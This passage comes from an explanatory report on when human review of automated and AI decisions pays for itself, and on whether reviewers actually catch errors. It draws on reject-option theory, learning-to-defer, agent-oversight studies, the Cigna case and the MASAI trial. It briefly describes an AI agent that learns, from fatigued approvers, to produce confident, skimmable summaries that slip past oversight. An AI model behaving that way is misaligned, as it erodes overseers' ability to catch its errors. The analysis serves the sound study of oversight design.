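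The two results are compatible. A single AI-assisted feature may be as easy to extend as any other, while a project that quickly accumulates such features becomes large and hard to change. The study of projects is closer to what a company would experience, but it is observational. A configuration file showed that somebody had tried Cursor but not how much the team used it, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools.

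Both studies also describe tools from 2024 and 2025. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan to study software across successive releases, notes that existing work concentrates on short-term measures and that the long-term effect is poorly understood. That effect may depend on who maintains the code. If AI agents make the later changes, a team could tolerate code that people find hard to follow, at least until an agent fails and a person has to take over. Borg and colleagues expect that people will need to be able to change code by hand for the foreseeable future, and warn that developers who leave too much of the thinking to AI may lose their understanding of the code.

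### What people contribute

People can shorten repairs by spotting faults that the system does not report. A caseworker who notices that several refused claimants have the same employer may suspect that the software is misreading that employer's payslips. People can also improvise while the system is down. If B stops for three days, a few caseworkers could decide the most urgent claims by hand.

Caseworkers can also absorb a change in the rules. Suppose the office runs B but employs enough caseworkers to decide 40 claims a day, at $30 each. That costs $300,000 a year, or $3 for each of the 100,000 claims. When the new rule arrives, the caseworkers handle the 10% of claims it affects while engineers spend 80 days updating the software. B's full cost that year is about $25 a claim instead of $34.80. In a year without a rule change, it is $25 instead of $22, unless the caseworkers do other useful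 work. Keeping them is worthwhile if such changes come more often than about once every four years, but a manager who minimises unit cost sees only a rise from $2 to $5.

Automation can also be easier to change than a trained workforce. The Christian Science Monitor describes an automated Seiko plant that could make 3,000 different watches and switch between models in about 15 seconds. In the claims office, D adopts a new rule in two days and A in five, because updating the software is quicker than teaching the rule to every caseworker and correcting those who forget it. An organisation that expects frequent changes may therefore choose more automation, provided it is easy to change.

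These designs still need people, but for different work. Seiko's plant employed 40 engineers, who introduced three new models a day rather than tending machines. D needs staff who understand the benefit rules well enough to edit them. Neither job involves examining individual watches or claims, so an organisation can keep people to adapt its system without having them review its output. That could be a problem for D, because one badly edited rule affects every claim it covers.

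## How much human review a cost-minimising design keeps

A caseworker's review of a claim costs the office money whether or not the software got the claim right. It saves money only if the software was wrong, the caseworker notices, and the office counts the loss she prevents. A designer who minimises cost will therefore have people review only some claims, or none.

### When a review pays for itself

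Let *p* be the probability that the software's decision on a case is wrong, and *d* the detection rate, which is the share of errors put before reviewers that they find and correct. Let *L* be the counted loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the office pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected total is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The review lowers the total if

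*pdL* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Dividing both sides by *dL* gives the error probability above which a review pays:

*p* > *c* / (*dL*)

In design C, the software decides every claim for $2 and flags 20% of them, or 20,000 a year, for a caseworker to review. A review costs $30, as much as having staff decide a claim from scratch under design A, so the unit cost is $2 + 20% × $30 = $8. Without review, 5,000 decisions a year would be wrong, including 4,000 (20%) of those flagged. Reviewers catch 75% of the errors in flagged claims and correct 3,000 decisions. That leaves 2,000 errors a year, which is the 2% error rate given for C earlier.

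| Counted loss per error | Review pays above | Flagged claims (20% wrong) | Other claims (1.25% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40% | No review | No review |
| $200 | 20% | Tie | No review |
| $400 | 10% | Review | No review |
| $3,200 | 1.25% | Review | Tie |

If the office counts an error as a $400 loss, reviewing a flagged claim prevents an average loss of 20% × 75% × $400 = $60, twice what the review costs. If it counts an error as $100, the review prevents only $15, so the office would save money by not reviewing flagged claims. C would then have the same unit cost and error rate as B. At $200, the review prevents exactly as much loss as it costs, which is why B and C tied at that figure earlier.

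The review rate jumps from zero to 20% at $200 because the office treats all flagged claims alike. Suppose the software could also sort them by risk into four groups of 5,000:

| Flagged claims | Share wrong | Review pays if the counted loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 40% | $100 |
| Second group | 24% | $167 |
| Third group | 12% | $333 |
| Lowest risk | 4% | $1,000 |

An office that counts $400 would now review 15,000 claims instead of 20,000. About 150 more errors a year would get through, but the full cost would fall from $16 to $15.10 a claim. An office that counts $150 would review the 5,000 riskiest claims instead of none. Better sorting can therefore lower or raise the amount of review.

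The cost *c* is what the office would save by skipping a review, and that amount depends on when the office decides. If salaried caseworkers have nothing else to do this month, one more review costs almost nothing, and even a small benefit justifies it. When managers set next year's staffing, the cost is $30 again.

If the reviewers are fully occupied, each review displaces another one. C can handle 2,000 claims a day because that volume produces 400 flagged claims, as many as the staff can examine. Above that volume, the office would have to rank flagged claims by *pdL* and work down the list until the reviewers ran out of time, so some reviews worth more than $30 would not happen.

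### Delay and false alarms

A review can also delay the decision, and a reviewer can change a decision that was right. Let *w* be the cost of the delay, *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change (the false-alarm rate) and *F* the loss from each such change. The review now pays if

*pdL* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Suppose a delay costs $10 per claim, reviewers wrongly change 5% of correct decisions, and each wrong change causes the same loss as any other error.

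| Costs included | At a $400 loss, review pays above | Review of C's flagged claims pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 10% | $200 |
| Review and delay | 13.3% | $267 |
| Review and false alarms | 15.6% | $273 |
| All three | 18.8% | $364 |

When all three costs are counted, reviewing the flagged claims is only just worthwhile at $400. Claimants bear most of the delay, so an office that ignores their losses will make review look cheaper than it is. Ignoring their losses from errors has the opposite effect, because it makes review look less useful. An office with a target for days to decision may give delay a lot of weight and errors almost none. It could avoid some delay by paying a flagged claim first and reviewing it afterwards, though it might then have to recover the money.

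False alarms can make review harmful even when it is free. If caseworkers reviewed the 80,000 claims that C does not flag, they would correct 750 of the 1,000 errors, but at a 5% false-alarm rate they would also make 3,950 correct decisions wrong. C's 2% error rate assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision. At the same false-alarm rate, they would make 800 correct decisions wrong among the flagged claims, which would raise C's error rate to 2.8%.

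When a language model replaces the human reviewer, each review costs very little, so false alarms may become the main cost. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error, against a customer's criteria. The models rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations. But in the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly reached and checked them.

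If that model caught every error, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, a free review by it would reduce expected costs only when the original answer had more than a 37% chance of being wrong. At the higher false-alarm rate, the threshold would be 49%. These figures are based on one model in a test where the evidence of each error was always visible, and the two most advanced models barely changed their behaviour. An organisation could also have a person check each rejection, so that a false alarm would add the cost of a human review instead of causing a wrong decision.

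### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow set out the basic rule in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow let the machine decline to classify a pattern, which he called rejecting it. The decision depends on the costs of a correct answer (*W*c), a rejection (*W*r) and an error (*W*e). The machine should reject a pattern when the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds

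*t* = (*W*r − *W*c) / (*W*e − *W*c)

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule more generally, as rejecting when the expected loss from the prediction is at least the cost of rejecting. If a correct decision costs the claims office nothing extra, a rejection costs $30 and an error costs $400, Chow's threshold is 7.5%. The review rule gives 10% because reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, which still cause a loss, whereas a rejection under Chow's rule has a fixed cost. If reviewers caught every error, the two rules would be the same.

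In the 1970 paper, Chow calculated how quickly errors fall as a machine rejects more cases. One of his examples has two equally common classes and a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class. His formulas give these results when the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart:

| Threshold | Cases rejected | Errors remaining, as a share of all cases | Errors avoided per 100 additional rejections |
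|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 15.9% | |
| 40% | 10% | 11.5% | 45 |
| 30% | 20% | 7.7% | 35 |
| 20% | 33% | 4.5% | 25 |
| 10% | 52% | 1.8% | 15 |

The last column falls because the machine rejects its most doubtful cases first. Chow proved that the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise always equals the threshold. An organisation that wants very few errors therefore has to send human reviewers many cases that the machine would have got right.

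The table starts at 50% because a machine choosing between two answers can always pick the more likely one, which is right at least half the time. If the office counts the cost of an error as less than $80, its threshold exceeds 50%, so it would never review a claim that can only be granted or refused, however poor the software was.

The rule requires an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The claims office could set one threshold for grants and another for refusals. If its software estimated a 5% chance of error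 for a group of answers that were wrong 15% of the time, an office counting $400 per error would skip reviews that cost $30 each and would have prevented an average loss of $45.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to doubt a prediction. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relationship between the information and the answer. For example, two claimants may have identical records but different entitlements because the form does not ask about a relevant fact, and more examples would not help the software tell them apart. The second is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data, such as a claim with a new kind of payslip.

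A confidence threshold suits ambiguous claims better than novel ones, because software can be confident and wrong about a kind of document it has never seen. The office could add a separate filter that compares each claim with past claims and sends unfamiliar ones to a caseworker. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any predictor and makes clear why a claim was referred. But it shares no information with the predictor, so it cannot always make use of the predictor's mistakes, and designers typically use it only to detect novel cases.

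### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule hands over the cases that are hardest for the machine, but they may be hard for a person too. Learning-to-defer systems are designed to predict whether the machine or the person will do better on each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) makes the cost of handing over a case depend on the case, the right answer and the expert's prediction. The system learns a classifier and a rule for choosing between it and the expert, to minimise the combined expected cost of classifier and expert.

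An expert may also have information that the machine lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of diagnosis from chest X-rays, where a doctor may have the patient's medical records while the AI has only the image.

The difference matters for the claims office if its reviewers are better at some claims than others. Suppose it flags two kinds:

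| | Illegible form | Payslip that conflicts with other records |
|---|---|---|
| Share the software gets wrong | 30% | 12% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 90% |
| Average loss prevented per review, at $400 | $12 | $43 |
| Worth a $30 review? | No | Yes |

Software that flagged claims for review based only on its uncertainty would send the illegible forms first, although caseworkers can seldom read them either. Caseworkers can resolve a conflicting payslip by calling the employer, but for an illegible form it may be better to ask the claimant for a new copy.

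Later work adds practical limits. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) covers teams whose members can each handle a limited number of cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes that earlier methods generally assume that designers already have the information they need about experts' costs, or can collect it with no limit on spending. The claims office would have the same difficulty, because it would need somebody to decide a sample of reviewed claims again to learn its detection rate for each kind of claim. The 75% used for design C is invented, and a real office that guessed this number could easily review the wrong claims.

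### Least cost for a required reliability

Putting a price on an error may be difficult or unacceptable, particularly in medicine. An organisation can instead set a minimum reliability and look for the cheapest design that reaches it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this approach to AI agents. Their framework comes mainly from researchers at the company Scale AI and measures how often an agent and its reviewers together get a case right:

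reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success

Reviewers' success is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, including those the agent had already got right, so it is usually higher than the detection rate. For C's flagged claims, it is 80% + 20% × 75% = 95%. The design's reliability is therefore 80% × 98.75% + 20% × 95% = 98%. If every review costs the same, the cheapest design that reaches a target is the one with the lowest review rate.

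Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. Each case was a question about a hospital patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a confidence threshold would stand, and a clinician would review the rest.

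The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To reduce the risk of choosing a threshold that met the target only by chance, they aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the test reached the target.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 72.8% without review and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had 72.5%, both measured on the first half of the cases. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. For Sonnet 5, the calculation was

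70.4% × 83.7% + 29.6% × 90% ≈ 85.6%

This is well above 76%, partly because of the safety margin and partly because a system that outputs only certain confidence values allows only certain thresholds. Even without a margin, Sonnet 5 needed 12.0% review and GPT-5.4 needed 29.3% to reach an estimated reliability of 80% on the test cases.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 made about equally many mistakes, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. When one right and one wrong verdict from the same system are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Across the 16 systems, this measure was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a buyer could not infer the review rate from a benchmark score. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels and could qualify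 at 76% only if a person reviewed every case.

The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed these cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, however hard the cases were. When they lowered this figure to 80%, the average review rate across all systems and 31 targets rose from 53% to 76%. At the 76% target, GPT-5.4 would need a review rate of 27.2% with perfect reviewers, 39.2% with reviewers who are 90% accurate, and 68.8% with reviewers who are 80% accurate. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 5 are 25.6%, 29.6% and 41.6%. The gap between the two systems therefore depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the reviewers.

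The review rates also depend on what counts as success. When the researchers counted a correct verdict as a failure if the system had made a serious procedural error in reaching it, the average review rate rose from 53% to almost 70%, with reviewers still assumed to succeed 90% of the time. The costs and delays of review were also assumptions, so the study is useful for demonstrating the method but provides only weak evidence of what a hospital would spend.

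A reliability target and a price on errors can lead to opposite responses to poor reviewers. Suppose one version of the claims office counts each error as a $400 cost, while another must keep wrong decisions to 3% with as little review as possible. Both use C's software and cannot sort the flagged claims any further.

| Detection rate | Review rate when counting $400 per error | Lowest review rate for at most 3% wrong |
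|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | Cannot reach the target |

As reviewers get worse, the office with the target has to review more, until even reviewing everything doesn't meet the target. A high review rate can therefore be a sign of poor review. The office with a price keeps the same reviews for a while, then drops them all once a review no longer prevents enough loss to cover its cost.

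A target also implies a price for each error prevented. Under design C, cutting wrong decisions from 5% to 2% costs $200 per error prevented, because the reviewers work on flagged claims. Getting to 1.9% would mean starting on the unflagged claims, at $3,200 per error prevented. The office would spend another $320,000 a year to prevent 100 errors. A manager who thinks of 1.9% as a small improvement might reconsider the target after seeing that figure.

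### Where an agent's running costs go

In *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of an AI agent that handles a customer service task in banking. Another 20–25% goes on tokens, the units of text AI providers charge for. When an agent instead signs up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10–20% of its runs.

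McKinsey, a consultancy, does not explain how it arrived at these figures. They exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure, and McKinsey notes that tokens cost much more in work such as writing code. The estimate suggests that oversight can be an agent's largest running cost, but it does not establish what share is typical.

Where this arithmetic holds, it explains why managers look for savings in oversight. Suppose each run has a variable cost of $1.00, of which 73 cents is oversight and 22 cents is tokens. Halving the price of tokens saves 11 cents. Cutting review by a third saves 24 cents, more than the office would save if tokens were free. If token prices do halve, oversight rises to 82% of the remaining cost even though it costs the same as before, which makes it an even more obvious place to cut.

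McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need an exception and reviews become simpler. This could save money without letting more errors through, but other ways of saving the same amount would not. Design C spends $6 of its $8 per claim on review, and the office could halve that in several ways:

| Change to design C | Unit cost | Wrong decisions | Full cost at $400 |
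|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $8 | 2% | $16 |
| Flag half as many claims, with the same number of errors among them | $5 | 2% | $13 |
| Halve the cost of a review by presenting the evidence better | $5 | 2% | $13 |
| Halve the cost of a review by hurrying, which halves the detection rate | $5 | 3.5% | $19 |
| Review a random half of the flagged claims | $5 | 3.5% | $19 |

All four changes save $300,000 a year in the office's accounts. The first two also lower the full cost, while the last two raise it by $3 a claim. A manager who sees only the unit cost has no reason to prefer the first two, which may also take longer to arrange. The same is true of a manager who counts the cost of errors but misses most of it because it falls on claimants.

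Cheaper review can lead to more review. If better presentation of the evidence cut the cost of reviewing a claim from $30 to $15 and reviewers still caught 75% of errors, reviewing C's flagged claims would save money at any counted loss above $100, instead of $200. An office that counts a loss of $150 would then start reviewing 20,000 claims a year that it had previously left to the software.

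## Whether human review catches errors

Design C cuts the claims office's wrong decisions from 5% to 2% only if its reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the claims they review. A real office could not learn this rate from its ordinary records. Suppose reviewers change the decision on 15% of flagged claims. They could be catching 75% of the errors if 20% of the original decisions were wrong, or 30% if half were wrong. The office cannot tell which without knowing how many wrong decisions its reviewers let through.

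Researchers can sometimes find out whether human review catches errors by planting errors, using cases whose right answers they already know, or waiting for missed errors to come to light, as a missed cancer usually does.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. For a caseworker who sees "refuse" next to a flagged claim, agreeing is quick and usually right. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

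Attention also fades when errors are rare. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge cites earlier research on people watching for infrequent signals. She concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

Better software may improve the final result less than expected if reviewers pay less attention when errors are rarer and so catch a smaller share of them. In design C, 4,000 of the 20,000 flagged claims are wrong, and reviewers who catch 75% of these errors let 1,000 through. If an upgrade halved the errors to 2,000 but reviewers became less attentive and caught only 50%, they would still let 1,000 through.

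Bainbridge's best-known argument is that operators who once ran a process by hand lose the skill when they only watch a machine run it, and that their successors may never acquire it. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. A manager who minimises unit cost would probably spend the least on training for these systems, since it looks least necessary when people seldom step in.

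She also points out that a designer installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more information than the operator can, or works faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks plausible.

The last cause is workload. A reviewer with more cases has less time for each, and may not reach some of them at all.

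Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make most of these problems worse. A user who has to keep approving an agent's actions may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, so tired users who approve anything fluent teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

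Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the evidence comes from studies of other technologies, laboratory tasks and users' own accounts, so their position paper makes a plausible case but doesn't measure how far an agent's overseer declines. One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. That difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, though they may still adapt.

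### People and AI deciding together

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

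Two of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the first, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone did better still. In the second, the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. Across the whole set, combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

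In the claims office, caseworkers who decide claims from scratch under design A are wrong 3% of the time. The software is wrong on 20% of the claims that design C flags, so a caseworker is probably more accurate on those. It is wrong on only 1.25% of the other claims, so a caseworker who overruled it freely there could easily make the results worse.

These experiments do not measure detection rates directly. In nearly all of them, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision, whereas C sends people only selected cases. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier. If newer systems are better than people at more tasks, the result weakens the case for human review in general. But average accuracy gives all errors equal weight, and a reviewer who makes a few small mistakes but stops one disastrous payment may still be worth having.

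### How workload changes accuracy

The usual formula for deciding when a review is worthwhile uses a fixed detection rate. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, let the rate vary with the number of cases a person has. Their participants had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. Clicking on an object displayed its speed, altitude and other details, which participants could use with a decision tree to classify it. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would identify 87% of the hostile objects and mislabel 4.6% of the others.

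The results came within about ten percentage points of a simple model. In the model, each object takes 12 seconds, so a person can finish ten, and the computer labels the rest at random. With 15 objects, the share of hostile ones identified is then

(10 × 87% + 5 × 50%) / 15 ≈ 75%

and the share of harmless objects mislabelled rises from 4.6% to about 20%.

The experiment assigned random labels to objects that participants didn't finish, which caused part of the fall. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when people run out of time than of whether hurried people judge worse. Kaza and colleagues also discarded data from 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of their tasks. This excluded the slowest people, so a typical group might do worse under load.

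If a reviewer's accuracy depends on her workload, sending her one more case can make her less accurate on all the others. Kaza and colleagues account for this by comparing every possible workload *w*. For each *w*, they calculate the expected cost of each case if the machine decides it, minus the expected cost if a person with *w* cases decides it. The machine picks the *w* cases with the largest differences for the person to review and adds up the total expected cost. It then chooses the *w* with the lowest total.

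They tested this on new participants, 14 of whom produced valid data. The machine received 30 objects at a time and used a cruder decision tree than the human operators. One policy always referred seven objects, chosen without using the machine's observations of them. The second used the calculation above to choose which objects to refer and how many, and rarely referred more than nine. The total penalty for mistakes was significantly lower under the second policy. Both policies referred a similar number of objects overall, so the improvement came mainly from giving people the cases where they could help most.

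The participants never saw the machine's answer, so automation bias could not affect them. A claims office that displays the software's decision would have both problems.

### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the functions were correct. Two failed an automatic check, which came with a comment exposing the fault. The other two each had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a written requirement. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own tests or question the agent.

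Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, a detection rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't learn its detection rate by asking reviewers how sure they are. If C's caseworkers caught 39% of errors instead of 75%, a $30 review would be worth its cost only when the chance of a $400 error was at least 19%, instead of 10%.

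In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what was required, but it often could not have revealed the defect. For example, one function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

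In 40 tasks, participants tested a risk related to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more repairs came about in other ways. A manager who counted tests run or messages sent to the agent would have rated nearly everyone as diligent.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This fits the idea that careful review takes time, but they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code.

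The share of silent defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. The differences by skill level support Bainbridge's concern in one respect, because an overseer who loses her programming skill would probably catch fewer defects. They do not show that using agents causes that loss.

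The participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the next three. One said the results made him suspect a trap. This improvement came within a single session, so Mitchell and colleagues may still be right about long-term decline.

The effect of a visible failure may have been brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates on individual tasks ranging from 8% to 75%.

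Four of every six tasks contained a fault, probably far more than most users of a good agent would encounter, and reviewers would find it harder to stay alert if faults were rarer. But the functions were short exercises, and at least one participant put in less effort because the stakes felt low. Developers who know their own code and will have to deal with the consequences might do better.

### Hurried review in the claims office

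In the earlier example of hurried review in design C, halving the cost of a review from $30 to $15 also halved the detection rate. If the rate instead falls further, from 75% to 30%, caseworkers correct 1,200 of the 4,000 wrong decisions among the flagged claims, and 3,800 of the year's 100,000 decisions remain wrong.

| Review of flagged claims | Cost per review | Detection rate | Unit cost | Wrong decisions | Full cost at $400 |
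|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $30 | 75% | $8 | 2% | $16 |
| Hurried | $15 | 30% | $5 | 3.8% | $20.20 |
| A signature only | $1 | 0% | $2.20 | 5% | $22.20 |
| None | – | – | $2 | 5% | $22 |

Hurrying still saves the office $300,000 a year, but it now lets 1,800 more errors through, which cost $720,000 at $400 each. A manager who assumed that caseworkers would still catch 75% of errors would expect the full cost to fall to $13, and would discover the mistake only by measuring the detection rate.

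Reviewing more claims in the same hours doesn't help either. A caseworker who carefully reviews 40 flagged claims will find about six of the eight errors among them. If she hurries through 80, she will find about five of sixteen. The office can report twice as many reviews, even though she has corrected fewer decisions.

In this example, hurried review never has the lowest total cost. If the office counts a loss of less than $200 per error, skipping review costs least, and if it counts more than $200, careful review does. An office that knew these figures and could choose freely would therefore never choose hurried review.

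If a rule requires a person to review every flagged claim, the office can no longer drop review, but it can comply for 20 cents a claim by having somebody sign the software's decision without examining it. If the office counts each error as a $100 loss, signing is the cheapest way to comply. The rule then adds to the cost without preventing any errors, because it requires a review but doesn't specify what the review should achieve.

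### Nominal review and Cigna

A nominal review is one that formally takes place but catches almost no errors. The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. In March 2023, a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. When they did not match, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on denials in batches.

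According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month. ProPublica noted that doctors are expected under many states' insurance laws and rules to examine such cases before the insurer refuses payment on medical grounds.

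Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. It also noted that the review happens after the patient has received care, so it does not stop anyone from getting treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill.

The figures measure time, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the doctors caught errors. ProPublica did not report how many of the claims put forward were wrong, or how many of those the doctors caught. But nobody can open and read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so if that average is right, the review was nominal for errors that show only in the record.

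Cigna's strongest defence would be that the matching was so accurate that doctors had few errors to catch. That might justify automating the denials, but it would also mean that the doctors' signatures did little to make them more accurate.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 in a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to proceed. The judge did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had properly reviewed the insurance claims, because at that stage a court considers whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid legal claim.

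### Fewer readings in breast screening

Cutting human review can also work well. The best evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. One group received this double reading.

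In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read the rest, roughly a tenth of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before displaying the marks, which may have limited automation bias.

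*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines the final results with the earlier figures and with counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

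| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The last row is calculated from the rows above it. For example, screening with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers that appeared.

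The choice of outcome matters because a bad design could score well on each of the other measures. A programme could cut readings by 44% by dropping second readings at random. It could find more cancers by detecting slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone, leading women to undergo unnecessary treatment. Detecting these harmless cancers would also raise the share of cancers found at screening. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of early, non-invasive cancer, which is somewhat reassuring.

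Interval cancers are a better test of whether removing readings did harm, because they include the cancers that radiologists missed. According to Lund University, they are also typically more aggressive. But they are uncommon and take time to appear, so the trial needed about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up.

The researchers treated interval cancers as a constraint, deciding in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if the data could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. Lund University announced the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer cases with AI-supported screening, but chance could easily explain that difference. The trial supports the claim that the new method is not much worse on this measure,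 but does not establish that it is better.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, though finding them earlier could still help, and some might never have caused harm. A manager who looked only at the 29% rise in detection would probably overestimate the benefit to patients.

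MASAI is still strong evidence that less human review need not mean more missed errors. The design kept second readings for the mammograms most likely to show cancer and gave radiologists AI assistance with the others. Because the trial tested fewer readings and AI assistance together, it cannot separate their effects. A hospital that reduced readings without adding the assistance could get worse results.

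A radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it does not show what would happen without one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of research up to 2025, also cautions that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown increased detection. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. Radiologists who train with AI from the beginning might be better or worse at noticing what it misses.

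## The argument that cost metrics crowd out human oversight

The MASAI trial of breast screening showed that less human review does not always mean worse results. Crowding out occurs only when the metric in use causes oversight to fall below the level that full cost would justify.

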